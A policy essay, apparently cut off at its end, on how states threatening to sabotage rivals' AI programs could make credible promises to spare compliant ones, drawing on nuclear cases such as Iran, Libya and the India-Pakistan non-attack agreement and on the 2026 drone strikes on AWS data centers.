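The promise to Ukraine lasted about 19 years, the one to Libya about seven, and the one to Iran less than three. In each case, a later leader broke an earlier leader's promise. Obama and David Cameron attacked a ruler whom Bush and Blair had reassured, Putin invaded a country whose borders Boris Yeltsin had promised to respect, and Trump left the deal that Obama had made. This fits the argument that changes of government weaken promises, but these three cases stand out partly because the promises failed. Kazakhstan and Belarus signed memorandums like Ukraine's in 1994, and no signatory has attacked either of them, although governments have changed many times.

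There are too few cases to estimate precisely how often states that give up nuclear weapons efforts are later attacked, and the estimate depends heavily on which states are counted. Of the five states in this group that gave up nuclear weapons or an unfinished program (South Africa, Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Libya), two were later attacked by a government that had promised or implied restraint. If every such state faced the same chance of attack, two in five would be consistent with a chance anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent, using a 95 percent confidence interval. Adding Argentina, Brazil, Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan, which dropped nuclear weapons efforts and were not attacked, changes the range to about 3 to 56 percent. Adding Iraq would raise it again.

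A state deciding whether to comply also needs to know what happens to those that refuse. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Iran was enriching uranium to high levels when it was attacked in 2025. North Korea and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without being attacked this way. These cases suggest that a state is most at risk when it is close to having a weapon but does not yet have one.

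Iran's decision in 2015 shows that a government can see another ruler disarm and fall and still accept a deal, if the deal leaves it something of value and it has some reason to expect sanctions relief. The American withdrawal in 2018 shows that a state can keep its side of a deal, under close inspection, and still be punished. None of the cases shows how a promise would work between states as evenly matched as the United States and China, because in each breach a stronger state acted against a weaker one.

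The 2015 Iran deal is the closest of these cases to a limit on intelligence recursion, because Iran could continue nuclear work within set limits while inspectors watched. Trump objected less to the inspectors' findings than to the expiry dates of some limits and to what the deal left out, such as missiles and Iran's support for armed groups. Better monitoring of an AI program would not answer objections of that kind.

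## What the threatening state can do to be believed

A threatening state can ease many of these doubts by itself, without waiting for a treaty. A step is useful if it lowers q, the threatened state's estimate of the chance that it will be sabotaged despite complying, by more than it weakens the threat.

### Separating demands, restraining spoilers and sharing evidence

Pauly recommends giving each demand its own punishment, which the threatening state can lift separately. A state that yields on one issue then gains some relief even if other disputes continue. Separating the demands also suggests good faith, because the government has to rank them and disappoint the domestic groups that care about the ones it sets aside. A government that means to attack anyway has little reason to do that.

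The drawback is that a smaller threat backs each demand. Suppose the United States has threatened to answer a recursion with both sabotage and trade sanctions, which together make L = 60, and now reserves the sanctions for a dispute over Taiwan. L falls to 40. With B = 40, V = 100 and p = 0.7, the highest q at which the threatened state complies falls from 0.4 to about 0.33. The change is still worth making if it cuts q from 0.45 to 0.2, because the state then complies instead of crossing.

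The threatened state must also believe that the punishment will end. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the last chapter of his book, Pauly describes North Korea's suspicion that after a nuclear deal Washington would relabel its nuclear sanctions as sanctions over missiles or human rights. Between 2009 and 2019, the US Treasury added twice as many names to its sanctions lists as it removed. Pauly suggests a separate Treasury office for lifting sanctions, and expiry dates on new ones. Chip export controls could have expiry dates too, so that keeping them on a compliant state would require a new decision, but a state that had not complied might then try to wait them out.

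The most reassuring threat, in Pauly's view, is one that loses its force when the target complies. In 2016, Turkey threatened to send Syrian refugees into Europe unless the European Union helped pay for their care. Meeting the demand weakened the threat, because the money supported the refugees in Turkey. A threat to sabotage only data centers above a certain size is somewhat similar, because a state that never builds one has no data center that the threat covers.

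A threatening state with allies must show that it controls whether the punishment happens. It can bring a potential spoiler into the bargain, compensate it, or keep it away from the talks until they end, as Britain and the United States did with opponents of the Libyan agreement. Pauly cites Schelling and Jervis, who suggest that an adversary may learn most from overhearing a serious conversation with someone else. If Washington publicly refused to give an ally hacking tools for use against a compliant program, the program's government would learn more from that than from a private letter. But the ally might respond by sharing less intelligence or enforcing export controls less strictly, which would weaken the threat.

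Some spoilers work for the threatening state. In 2017, President Trump said the United States was "locked and loaded" against North Korea, while two members of his cabinet wrote that they had no interest in regime change. According to Pauly, a North Korean official could not understand how the two could contradict the president and called the United States "a divided country." One department's promise to spare an AI program would be hard to believe if officials in another were telling reporters about plans to attack it.

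A threatening state can share its evidence to ease its rival's fear that confessing will make matters worse. A careful suspect under interrogation admits only what the police already know, so investigators may get further by showing what they can prove. Similarly, a government could show its rival satellite pictures of an undeclared data center and an estimate of the chips inside. It could then explain that admitting to the site would reveal nothing new.

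If a government shares its intelligence with a rival, the rival may work out where the information came from and close off the source. The rival also learns what the government has missed. And sharing works only for a government that has something to share. According to Pauly, Western intelligence was good on Libya and Iran but poor on South Africa and Iraq. A government that knows little could instead promise not to punish past work that its rival discloses, but it would be making that promise before it knew what the work was.

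### Public promises, past restraint and continuing rewards

A leader may find a public promise harder to break than a private one. In *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (2017), the political scientists Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus modeled when states need such promises, or assurances. Threats are useful in most disputes, because there is usually a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, and a threat can win a better one. Assurances are necessary only when war would break out without them, either because the states put too little value on compromise settlements or because power is shifting. Both conditions could hold in a dispute over AI, since the threatened state might think a limited program hardly worth having and a recursion could shift power quickly.

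In the model, as Cebul and colleagues summarize it, leaders suffer politically at home if they break a public assurance. Political scientists call this an audience cost. It makes a leader willing to settle for less, so a compromise is easier to reach.

It is uncertain how much audiences punish leaders for breaking promises. Cebul and colleagues cite research suggesting that audience costs may be weak signals. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States gained from it. However, they cite a 2025 survey experiment in which audience costs made assurances credible. A dictator may have even less to fear. In September 1938, Hitler publicly called the Sudetenland his last territorial demand in Europe, and less than six months later his troops occupied Prague.

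Pauly thinks an explicit promise helped end the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy offered not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Historians working in Russian archives found that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was preparing to accept Kennedy's offer without the trade over Turkey. Pauly concludes that the promise mattered more than the trade, which he acknowledges is a minority view. Unlike most threatened states, the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons it could use to respond to a broken promise.

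In principle, a public promise to spare compliant programs doesn't weaken the threat against others. But when it is unclear whether a program has complied, a leader might hold back from sabotage for fear of seeming to break his word, which lowers p. Publicity also conflicts with the secrecy that keeps spoilers away. A government could resolve this by negotiating in secret and publishing the result, so that its successors could not claim not to know about it.

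A record of restraint makes any of these promises easier to believe. In May 2017, criminals linked to North Korea used a program called WannaCry to lock the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each. A week later, only about 300 victims had paid. Pauly argues that many of the others had no reason to expect their files back if they paid, though some may not have needed them badly. The hackers made little effort to restore the files.

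Cebul and colleagues cite Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it and then bound Germany with treaties. They credit this restraint with delaying an alliance between Russia and France. It had limits, since Bismarck had annexed Alsace-Lorraine from France, and his successors undid his work. A government could start a record of restraint on AI by publishing the result each time it reviewed a foreign program and left it alone. The survey experiment about China suggests that such a record need not weaken the threat.

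Demands made in bad faith would damage the threatening state's record. After the September 11 attacks, President Bush told the Taliban government to hand over Osama bin Laden and other terrorists or share their fate. He later explained that exposing the Taliban's defiance would "firm up our justification for a military strike." Pauly advises governments that have already decided to use force not to present it as something the target could avoid.

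Rewards help less than they seem to, because a payment does not remove the reasons for suspicion. A reward that continues only while both sides keep the bargain is more useful. Suppose the two states run a joint research program that is worth 20 to the threatened state and 5 to the threatening state, and that ends if either breaks its word. For the threatened state, B rises from 40 to 60, and V falls from 100 to 80 because crossing would now forfeit the reward. At p = 0.7, the highest tolerable q rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

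The threatening state also has more to lose. In the earlier example of when a strike is worthwhile, with S = 100, C = 6 and R = 8, the extra 5 raises the d at which attacking a compliant program becomes worthwhile from 0.14 to 0.19. The threat against a program that has crossed should stay as strong, since the reward has already ended. In practice, a government that valued the joint research might overlook small violations to keep it going.

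### Who may order a strike, and what must come first

In 1940, the German commander surrounding Rotterdam threatened to destroy it from the air and had bombers prepared to make the threat believable. The city surrendered, but his order to hold off reached the air base too late, and the bombers dropped 60 tons of explosives. Pauly uses the case to show that a government can break a promise through delay alone. Sabotage software that runs on a timer would carry the same risk.

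Written limits on who may order an attack would reduce this risk and make it harder for a new leader to break the promise on impulse. Existing American limits are weak, as Patell and Guest explain. Presidents have ordered limited strikes without asking Congress first, and government lawyers argued that the 2011 air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, which sets a 60-day limit on unauthorized hostilities. A 2014 bill, which Congress did not pass, would have covered only combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, so it would not have applied to a cyberattack on a data center or a single night of missile strikes.

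The rules on secret operations also have gaps. A president must normally inform the congressional intelligence committees within 48 hours of approving a covert action and before it begins. But in extraordinary circumstances he can tell only a group of eight congressional leaders. If he gives no advance notice, he must inform the committees "in a timely fashion," which the law does not define. Patell and Guest suggest replacing this phrase with a fixed deadline, and informing the armed services and foreign affairs committees of some operations.

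A stricter rule could require congressional leaders from both parties to approve any sabotage of a foreign AI program. Suppose they would approve 90 percent of the attacks a president wanted to make on programs that had crossed the threshold, but only 30 percent of those on compliant programs. The rule would then lower p from 0.7 to 0.63 and q from 0.45 to about 0.14. With p at 0.63, the threatened state tolerates a q of up to 0.26, so it would now comply. Applying the rule only to compliant programs would leave p at 0.7, but a president could then avoid the rule by declaring a program noncompliant.

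For that reason, the threatening state should also have to present its evidence and hear an answer before it attacks. This would catch some honest mistakes and give a rival that had crossed the threshold a chance to turn back. But the rival could use the time to hide equipment or finish the job. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM cited by Hendrycks and Khoja, thinks a recursion could finish in days or weeks, while they say most projections range from months to years. A two-week wait would be tolerable on their estimate but could be disastrous on his. The threatening state could ask its rival to suspend the disputed work while it answered. However, an unscrupulous government could then slow a compliant program by making repeated accusations.

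### An American promise not to exploit an AI lead

Patell and Guest, researchers at GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, ask how the United States could convince rivals of a harder promise, that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it overwhelming power. They argue that the promise would serve American interests by making a preventive war less likely, and note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes put stability ahead of the ability to win when designing its nuclear forces.

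Most of the threatening state's options for making its promise believable attach costs to the promise. These options differ in when the costs fall and whether the state can avoid them by keeping the promise. Others would make the promise difficult or impossible to break.

| Option | Example | Use for a promise to spare AI programs |
|---|---|---|
| Costs that fall only on a state that breaks its word | Public pledges that damage its reputation if it reneges | Good, because a single act of sabotage brings a smaller gain than world dominance |
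| Costs that fall whatever the state does later | Spending on research into making AI systems follow rules | Poor, because an insincere state would pay them too |
| Costs that a state recovers by keeping its word | Money or chips that a third party holds | Good, if the victim can prove sabotage |
| Regular diplomacy | Talks that continue as officials change | Helpful, but words alone are cheap |
| Limits on AI systems | Models trained to respect other countries' sovereignty, or chips that block dangerous capabilities | Limited, because sabotage does not require advanced AI |
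| Officials and procedures | Appointing people with a record of restraint, and closer congressional oversight of secret weapons programs | Good, because sabotage tools are likely to be secret |
| Weapons that work only in defense | Missiles that disable themselves over a rival's territory | Possible for missiles, hard for cyberattacks |
| Automatic penalties | A switch that cuts power to military data centers after a first strike | Risky, because a false alarm could trigger it |

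The argument against relying on sunk costs as a signal of restraint applies directly to sabotage. An aggressive state gains at least as much as a restrained one from persuading its rival not to fight, so it will spend as much to look restrained. Likewise, a government planning sabotage would gladly spend money to persuade a rival to open its data centers.

It is easier to make a broken promise costly enough when the promise is to spare compliant AI programs, because the state gains less by breaking it. In the earlier example, if overwhelming AI power let a state gain everything (S = 100) and attacking cost it 6, breaking a promise not to attack would have to cost it at least 94 to deter it. If sabotage also cost 6 and prevented an expected loss of 20, a cost of 14 would be enough.

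Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country where it has little control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if Washington broke its word. Unlike a deposit that Washington would eventually get back, the chips could stay there indefinitely. Patell and Guest worry that a deposit large enough to restrain an aggressive state would be politically impossible, and that a powerful state might take the chips back by force. Both problems are smaller for a promise to spare, since the deposit can be smaller and the threatening state need not be dominant. But the chips would not work as a deposit if nobody could trace the sabotage.

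The 2015 Iran deal has been cited as a precedent for automatic penalties. If a participant complained to the UN Security Council of serious violations, UN sanctions on Iran would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. That mechanism worked only against Iran. When the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran had no equivalent way to penalize it and could only stop keeping its own commitments. A promise to spare AI programs would need a penalty that fell on the threatening state.

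Patell and Guest conclude that restraint would be hard to make credible if rivals were sure that the United States would gain overwhelming power and wanted to use it against them. They think credible restraint is more feasible in practice because rivals are uncertain about both. A promise to spare compliant programs benefits from the same uncertainty, since it only has to lower q enough to make complying the better choice.

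### How clear the threshold must be

A threatened state can meet a condition only if it knows what the condition is. Hendrycks and Khoja nevertheless argue that threats can work without precise limits. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested the limit by bringing down the power grid. Laws also constrain people despite containing vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threat to act when a rival reaches "AGI" would be too vague to shape the rival's expectations, and they expect talks to clarify the limits over time.

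MIRI wants a limit that states can communicate clearly and monitor. It expects rivals to exploit a vague limit through "salami slicing," a series of steps each too small to justify an attack. Each new AI model speeds up research a little more, so there may be no obvious moment when human-led work becomes a recursion.

Hendrycks and Khoja's examples are stronger evidence about threats than about promises. A government can avoid retaliation for attacking the power grid by leaving it alone, but an AI laboratory has to keep working close to the limit, and its managers may not know which experiment would cross it. Vague laws are tolerable partly because courts hear both sides before punishing anyone and publish decisions that show others what is allowed, whereas a state that sabotages a data center makes the accusation, judges it and carries out the punishment itself.

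Vagueness about what would satisfy the threatening state can be worse still. In 1941, President Roosevelt tightened restrictions on oil exports to Japan, which got about 80 percent of its oil from the United States. He wanted to keep its leaders uncertain. When Japan offered concessions, he added conditions in September and ten more demands in November. Pauly argues that Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and chose war. He accepts that no theory of coercion can fully explain why a militaristic government made that choice.

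A laboratory can also cross a limit on capabilities by accident. MIRI notes that developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that improvements made after training can add abilities. A promise is better tied to limits on things the developer decides, such as the number of chips in a training run, because a government that wants to comply can then know that it is doing so.

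A threatening state could publish a safe zone in which it promises never to sabotage a program, and leave open how it would respond to work beyond it. A cautious rival would stay inside the zone, and a bolder one would not know how far past it could go. This would preserve most of the deterrent value that Hendrycks and Khoja see in ambiguity. Because the threatening state would give up the option of attacking anything inside the zone, it would have to set the upper limit well short of a recursion and review it as methods improved.

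### Whether Russia could believe an American promise

Hendrycks and Khoja claim that Russia would not believe American promises of peaceful use. They offer no evidence about Russian officials, but the claim is plausible. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja do not consider whether a state could build trust by demonstrating restraint.

If Russia distrusted every American promise equally, the proposal to spare compliant programs would fail, because Russia would expect sabotage whether or not it stopped short of a recursion. But a promise of peaceful use matters most once the United States has superintelligence, when Russia might have no way to punish a breach and little time to learn from one. A promise to spare Russia's program applies now, while Russia can still retaliate, and Washington would have to keep it every day in view of Russian officials. Russia also need not trust this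 promise completely, since a state in the usual example complies at any q up to 0.4.

The doubt about superintelligence returns if the United States goes on to build it. Suppose Russia's leaders see a 10 percent chance of ordinary sabotage after compliance, and a 20 percent chance that the United States will gain overwhelming power and take away whatever Russia has kept, which they could prevent by crossing first. The total risk of complying is then 28 percent, and they still comply. If they put the chance of American dominance at 40 percent, the total rises to 46 percent and they cross, even though the United States has not broken its promise to spare them.

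Distrust of American intentions can make a one-sided promise to spare compliant AI programs unconvincing, though it does not by itself rule out a believable promise. Washington would be more convincing if it held its own companies to the same threshold and let others verify their compliance. Doing so would also slow American AI development, a much greater sacrifice than making a public statement.

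### A sample pledge

A threatening state could put many of these measures into a short pledge to a government with a compliant program. The draft below is an illustration, and no government has proposed it.

1. *We will not attack or secretly interfere with your AI program while no training run uses more than the agreed number of chips, people approve the design of every new system, and inspectors can check both.* The agreed number may be out of date within a year or two. Human approval can become a formality if one person signs off on hundreds of AI-written designs a day. The clause also leaves open whether a violation by one company exposes every laboratory in the country.

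2. *We will settle other disputes by other means, and only war between us suspends this pledge.* A government that wanted to escape the pledge could call a naval clash a war. It could also bomb the power plant that supplies a data center and say it was aiming at something else, unless an agreement listed the plant as off limits.

3. *We will not help any other state to attack your program.* An ally may already have the intelligence and tools it needs, including some that the threatening state gave it years earlier. The clause also does nothing about a power that the threatening state cannot influence.

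4. *We will not punish you for past work that you disclose and have stopped.* If the disclosure revealed a hidden system far more capable than anyone had suspected, officials would argue that nobody had meant to forgive that. The threatened state would know this, and might leave out whatever it most needed to confess.

5. *If we believe you have crossed the limit, we will show you our evidence and wait fourteen days, provided you suspend the work in question.* The best evidence might come from a spy whom the threatening state would not expose. The rival might also keep working at a site that inspectors did not know about.

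6. *No official may order an attack on a program that inspectors have cleared unless the leaders of both parties in our legislature approve it in writing.* In a crisis, both parties might agree. An intelligence agency could also describe an operation as espionage and never ask. This wording suits a democracy, and a one-party state would need some other check that outsiders could see.

7. *If a neutral panel finds that we have broken this pledge, the country that hosts our chips will keep them.* The panel might never find proof, and the host might refuse to act against a powerful country. The threatened state could also damage its own equipment and blame the threatening state in order to trigger the penalty.

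8. *This pledge binds our successors unless they give one year's notice of withdrawal.* A new government could ignore the clause. Notice could also be dangerous. The threatened state would have a year in which to cross the threshold or harden its data centers, and the threatening state, expecting this, would be tempted to attack before the year was out.

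## Agreements that place listed or inspected sites off limits

A promise to spare a program is easier to apply when both governments know which sites it covers. India and Pakistan have had such a promise for their nuclear sites since 1991, and it has lasted through several rounds of fighting. Elsewhere, governments have bombed some reactors and enrichment plants even though international inspectors knew exactly where they were.

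### What India and Pakistan agreed

After Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, Pakistan began to fear a similar attack on its own uranium enrichment plants. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) describes intelligence reports that India might strike them, perhaps with Israeli help. In 1983, Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart in Vienna that Pakistan would respond to an attack by hitting nuclear facilities in Mumbai. Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi and President Zia-ul-Haq publicly promised in December 1985 not to attack each other's nuclear sites. The two countries signed a written agreement on December 31, 1988, and it came into force in January 1991.

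The agreement has three articles, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988) reproduces in full. Each country must refrain from "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other's nuclear installations and facilities. Neither may encourage or join such an action, so India could not lawfully help Israel strike Pakistan's sites. The protected sites include reactors, enrichment plants and stores of radioactive material, whether civilian or military. Every January 1, the two governments exchange the latitude and longitude of their sites.

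The agreement has no inspections, no procedure for disputes, no penalty and no clause on withdrawal. Pakistan wanted regular contacts to oversee it, but India suspected that these would lead to mutual inspections, and Pakistan gave way. Each government decides what to put on its list, and the lists are normally secret. Only the 1999 lists are available to the public, and their coordinates omit seconds. Mehmood calculates that a site could lie anywhere within a circle of up to 6 kilometers in radius, or about 113 square kilometers. For some sensitive sites, the two countries give the coordinates of a nearby town.

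Mehmood thinks this vagueness helps the agreement last, because neither country has to expose the weapons it relies on for deterrence. The vagueness also keeps outsiders from knowing whether a particular site is protected.

This promise differs from the assurance that accompanies a threat, because neither country had demanded that the other limit its program. Pakistan kept enriching uranium, and both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998 without breaking the agreement. A state that threatens to sabotage AI projects wants its rival to stay below a threshold, so its promise would have to depend on the rival doing so, a condition that India and Pakistan never had to enforce.

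### Whether the agreement held

India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999 and exchanged air strikes in 2019. Mehmood, writing in December 2024, found no verified case of either country attacking the other's nuclear sites, or planning to, since their 1988 agreement. In one scare, hours before its own nuclear tests in May 1998, Pakistan warned India against a joint attack with Israel, and India answered that it would honor the agreement.

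The hardest test came during four days of fighting in May 2025, when reports spread that India had struck Kirana Hills, an area linked to Pakistan's nuclear program. An Indian air marshal told reporters, "We have not hit Kirana Hills." General Anil Chauhan, India's recently retired defense chief, gave a different account in August 2026, according to The Tribune's *Former CDS's Kirana Hills remarks raise questions on India's Operation Sindoor*. He said India had sent many loitering munitions, drones that circle in search of a target, to look for Pakistani radars near the city of Sargodha. A drone that finds no radar within about two hours strikes a designated area instead. Chauhan said one of them "must have come and hit one of those hills."

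The IAEA had reported no release of radiation in Pakistan, but that did not settle whether a weapon had landed at Kirana Hills. It is also unclear whether India broke the agreement. The ban covers action "aimed at" causing damage, which arguably excludes an accident, and the public does not know whether the site is on Pakistan's list. Mehmood presumes that both armed forces enter the exchanged coordinates into their weapons as places to avoid. If Pakistan had listed the site and a weapon did land there, either India skipped this precaution or the precaution failed.

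Pakistan stayed quiet about the hit on Kirana Hills, according to Daily Pakistan's *India denied knowing about Pakistan's Nuclear Facility at Kirana Hills* (2026). India and Pakistan exchanged lists of nuclear installations again on January 1, 2026, according to Geo News' *Pakistan, India share lists of nuclear installations, prisoners* (2026). Pakistan could have used the hit as a reason to abandon the agreement but did not, so it evidently still valued the agreement.

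It is harder to judge how much credit the agreement deserves. *Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024) describes it as the only bilateral instrument that India and Pakistan have unfailingly implemented. Toby Dalton, a critic whom Mehmood answers, thinks deterrence is what keeps each country from attacking. Neither country bombed the other's nuclear sites before 1988 either, even when fear of an attack was at its height. In the earlier rule for when a strike is worthwhile, the prospect of retaliation is part of C, while the agreement adds to R. Because C is already so high, nobody can measure what R contributed.

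Mehmood replies that the agreement has had practical benefits. Commanders now need permission from political leaders to attack a nuclear site, and both countries appear to have relaxed the air defenses around their own sites. Some of this is inference, since war plans are secret.

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, a more elaborate agreement between India and Pakistan, has held up less well. It sends disputes over shared rivers to a neutral expert or a court of arbitration, but India suspended it in April 2025 after gunmen killed tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India lies upstream and could gain from ignoring the treaty, whereas attacking Pakistan's reactors would invite an attack on its own. Dispute procedures therefore can't replace a balance in which both sides lose by cheating.

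### Inspected reactors under attack

On June 7, 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had reported no violation. Israel argued that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make bombs and that inspections would not prevent it.

On June 19, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which strongly condemned the attack and called it a serious threat to the whole system of inspections. The Council held that Iraq was entitled to redress and urged Israel to open its nuclear facilities to inspectors, but it imposed no penalty. Israel paid no compensation and has never admitted IAEA inspectors to its reactor at Dimona. The United States, which had voted for the resolution, delayed a delivery of fighter jets to Israel for about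 two months. Israel therefore faced some consequences for breaking the norm against attacking inspected sites, but they were very small compared with the danger it thought it had removed.

Inspectors could account for the fuel that Iraq had declared, but Israel worried about what Iraq would do with a working reactor in five years, which inspectors could not predict. Iraq did later try to build a bomb, but Mehmood, citing Braut-Hegghammer's research, raises the possibility that Israel's strike accelerated its efforts.

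The IAEA's General Conference, in which all its member states vote, declared in resolutions of 1985 and 1990 that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law and the UN Charter. In 1987 it also noted the "urgency of concluding an international agreement" on the subject, Akhtar and Neog report. Diplomats at the Conference on Disarmament had drafted parts of such a treaty in the early 1980s, including protection for inspected sites, but the talks stalled. The Treaty of Pelindaba, which African states adopted in 1996, bans attacks on nuclear facilities but covers only Africa. The IAEA's resolutions do not oblige any government to defend an inspected site or to punish whoever bombs it.

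Attacks on nuclear sites continued. American aircraft bombed Iraqi nuclear facilities in 1991, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in 2025, including some that inspectors had been visiting. In May 2026, a drone hit an electrical generator outside the inner perimeter of the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates. Emirati officials said the drone came from the "western border" without elaborating, according to Geo News' *Pakistan strongly condemns drone attack on UAE nuclear energy plant* (2026). Pakistan called any deliberate attack on a nuclear facility a grave violation of international law.

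The IAEA also inspects hundreds of sites that nobody has attacked. Most are in countries that no neighbor wanted to bomb, so their safety is little evidence that inspection protects sites. Inspection has made attacks easier to condemn, but it has not reliably prevented them when an enemy was strong and badly frightened.

### What the law of war protects

The strictest treaty rule is Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* notes that it covers only dams, dykes and "nuclear electrical generating stations." It protects them only from attacks that might release floods or radiation and cause severe civilian losses. It does not cover research reactors such as Osirak or enrichment plants such as Natanz. A power station can also lose its protection if it gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations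 and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support.

Russia belongs to the protocol, but its forces attacked the Zaporizhzhia power plant in Ukraine in early 2022. Akhtar and Neog call this the first time a military operation directly targeted a working nuclear power plant. China has also joined the protocol. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and Israel has done neither.

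Article 56 would be a poor model for data centers, because bombing one would not cause harm comparable to a flood or a radioactive cloud. Data centers are protected only by the general rule that armed forces may attack only objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction brings a definite military advantage. A data center that serves only civilians therefore has the same protection as a civilian warehouse, but one that serves an army may lose that protection.

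### Attacks on commercial data centers in 2026

On March 1, 2026, during the war that followed the American and Israeli attack on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Two in the UAE were hit directly, and a nearby explosion damaged one in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centers, judged this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Banks, payment firms and a ride-sharing company reported disruptions.

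AWS said the strikes had cut power and damaged buildings, and that water from fire suppression had done more damage, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The guards, fences and cameras at such sites are meant to stop intruders, not missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported that Iran claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, though the claim came only from Iran. The sites in both countries were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reported that some customers had lost data permanently.

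Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had chosen the Bahrain site because AWS hosts American military work there, so Iran was not enforcing a limit on AI. AWS declined to comment. Sean Gorman, an American contractor, said the military's more sensitive cloud work stays in facilities inside the United States, but contractors' data might have been at the damaged sites. Outsiders could not check the Guards' statement or Gorman's, because cloud companies do not publish which customers use which building.

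The strikes show that cheap weapons can put large data centers out of use for months. This makes threats against AI programs more believable, at least where the target's owner cannot easily retaliate. It also gives a state that relies on a promise to spare its sites more reason to ask which buildings the promise covers.

### What a list of protected data centers would contain

A list for AI could be exchanged every year, as India and Pakistan do with theirs, but it would need more detail and a condition. The second column below is a sketch of such a list.

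| | India-Pakistan agreement | Possible list of data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | Nuclear sites of every kind, including those that make weapons material | Sites where AI work stays below the threshold |
| Information exchanged | Approximate coordinates | Exact boundaries, power and cooling equipment, number of advanced chips, operator |
| Who chooses the sites | Each government, as it likes | Each government, but it must list every site above an agreed number of chips |
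| Updates | Every January 1 and after any change | The same, with notice before large deliveries of chips |
| Inspection | None | Before listing and regularly afterward |
| Loss of protection | No provision | After a finding by a joint panel |

The list should give each data center's exact boundaries. Mike Chapple, a professor at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that data centers are massive and hard to hide. Publishing their boundaries would therefore reveal little, and it would help a military that intends to comply avoid an accident like the one at Kirana Hills. Each entry should include the substation and cooling plant, since an attacker could stop the computers by destroying either one.

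The ban should mention cyberattacks. The phrase "any action aimed at" causing damage probably covers them, but Mehmood recommends that India and Pakistan make this explicit. He also suggests that they settle whether spying on a site's computers is acceptable if it doesn't prepare for an attack. In a dispute over AI this question would come up constantly, because the same hidden access can be used for both spying and attack.

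India and Pakistan can leave a site off their lists, and Mehmood notes that the agreement does not settle whether an omitted site is a legitimate target. If governments had the same freedom with data centers, a state could list its ordinary sites and run a recursion in one it had left out. Requiring states to list every site above a certain size would close this gap, because failing to declare a large site would itself be a violation. Smaller sites could stay off the list and keep the ordinary protection of civilian buildings.

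A rival might refuse to agree to unconditional protection for sites. India proposed in 1994 and 1998 to extend the non-attack agreement to cities and economic targets. Pakistan declined because its weaker army relies on the threat to hit those targets. A state behind in AI would have a similar reason to keep the leader's data centers at risk until inspectors confirmed that they stayed below the threshold.

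### Privately owned and military sites

Governments control the nuclear sites that India and Pakistan list, but companies own most large data centers. The host government is the natural one to list a data center, since only it can admit inspectors and compel the owner to cooperate. That government may know little about what the data center is used for, though. The UAE could have listed the Amazon data centers on its soil, but it could hardly have vouched for every customer's work there.

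An entry might therefore need signatures from both the host government and the government of the country where the operator has its headquarters. The United States and China would also have to specify in any agreement between them whether it covered their companies' sites in third countries. Otherwise either government could attack the other's AI work in the Gulf or Southeast Asia without hitting a listed site.

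Listing a site for protection might make it cheaper to insure and more attractive to customers, but it would also reveal information that companies guard closely. Amazon, for example, does not normally disclose how many data centers it runs. Without a law requiring companies to report large sites, a government could not honestly promise that its list was complete.

Military use is the most difficult problem. The strictest solution would be to list only sites with no military customers and move all military work to unlisted buildings. This would address the reason Iran gave for its attack, but it conflicts with the way cloud computing works. Chapple told AP that data centers in the same zone shift work among themselves every day to balance the load, so a military task could end up in a listed building unintentionally. Operators could block this with software, but the armed forces would be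 reluctant to let a rival's inspectors confirm that the block worked.

India and Pakistan avoided the problem by protecting every nuclear site, whatever its purpose. Mehmood reports a theory that the phrase "installations and facilities" was meant to include military sites that neither country had yet admitted having. Governments could make a similar promise for data centers, agreeing not to attack a listed site over its AI work even if an army also used it. In a war over something else, the ordinary law would apply, and military use could make the site a target.

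This narrower promise is more realistic, since a government at war is unlikely to spare computers that guide its enemy's missiles. It would not have saved the Amazon sites, and it would not protect compliant programs in a war over Taiwan. But it would cover a peacetime attack on a program that someone fears, which is the danger a threat of sabotage creates.

### How a site would lose protection

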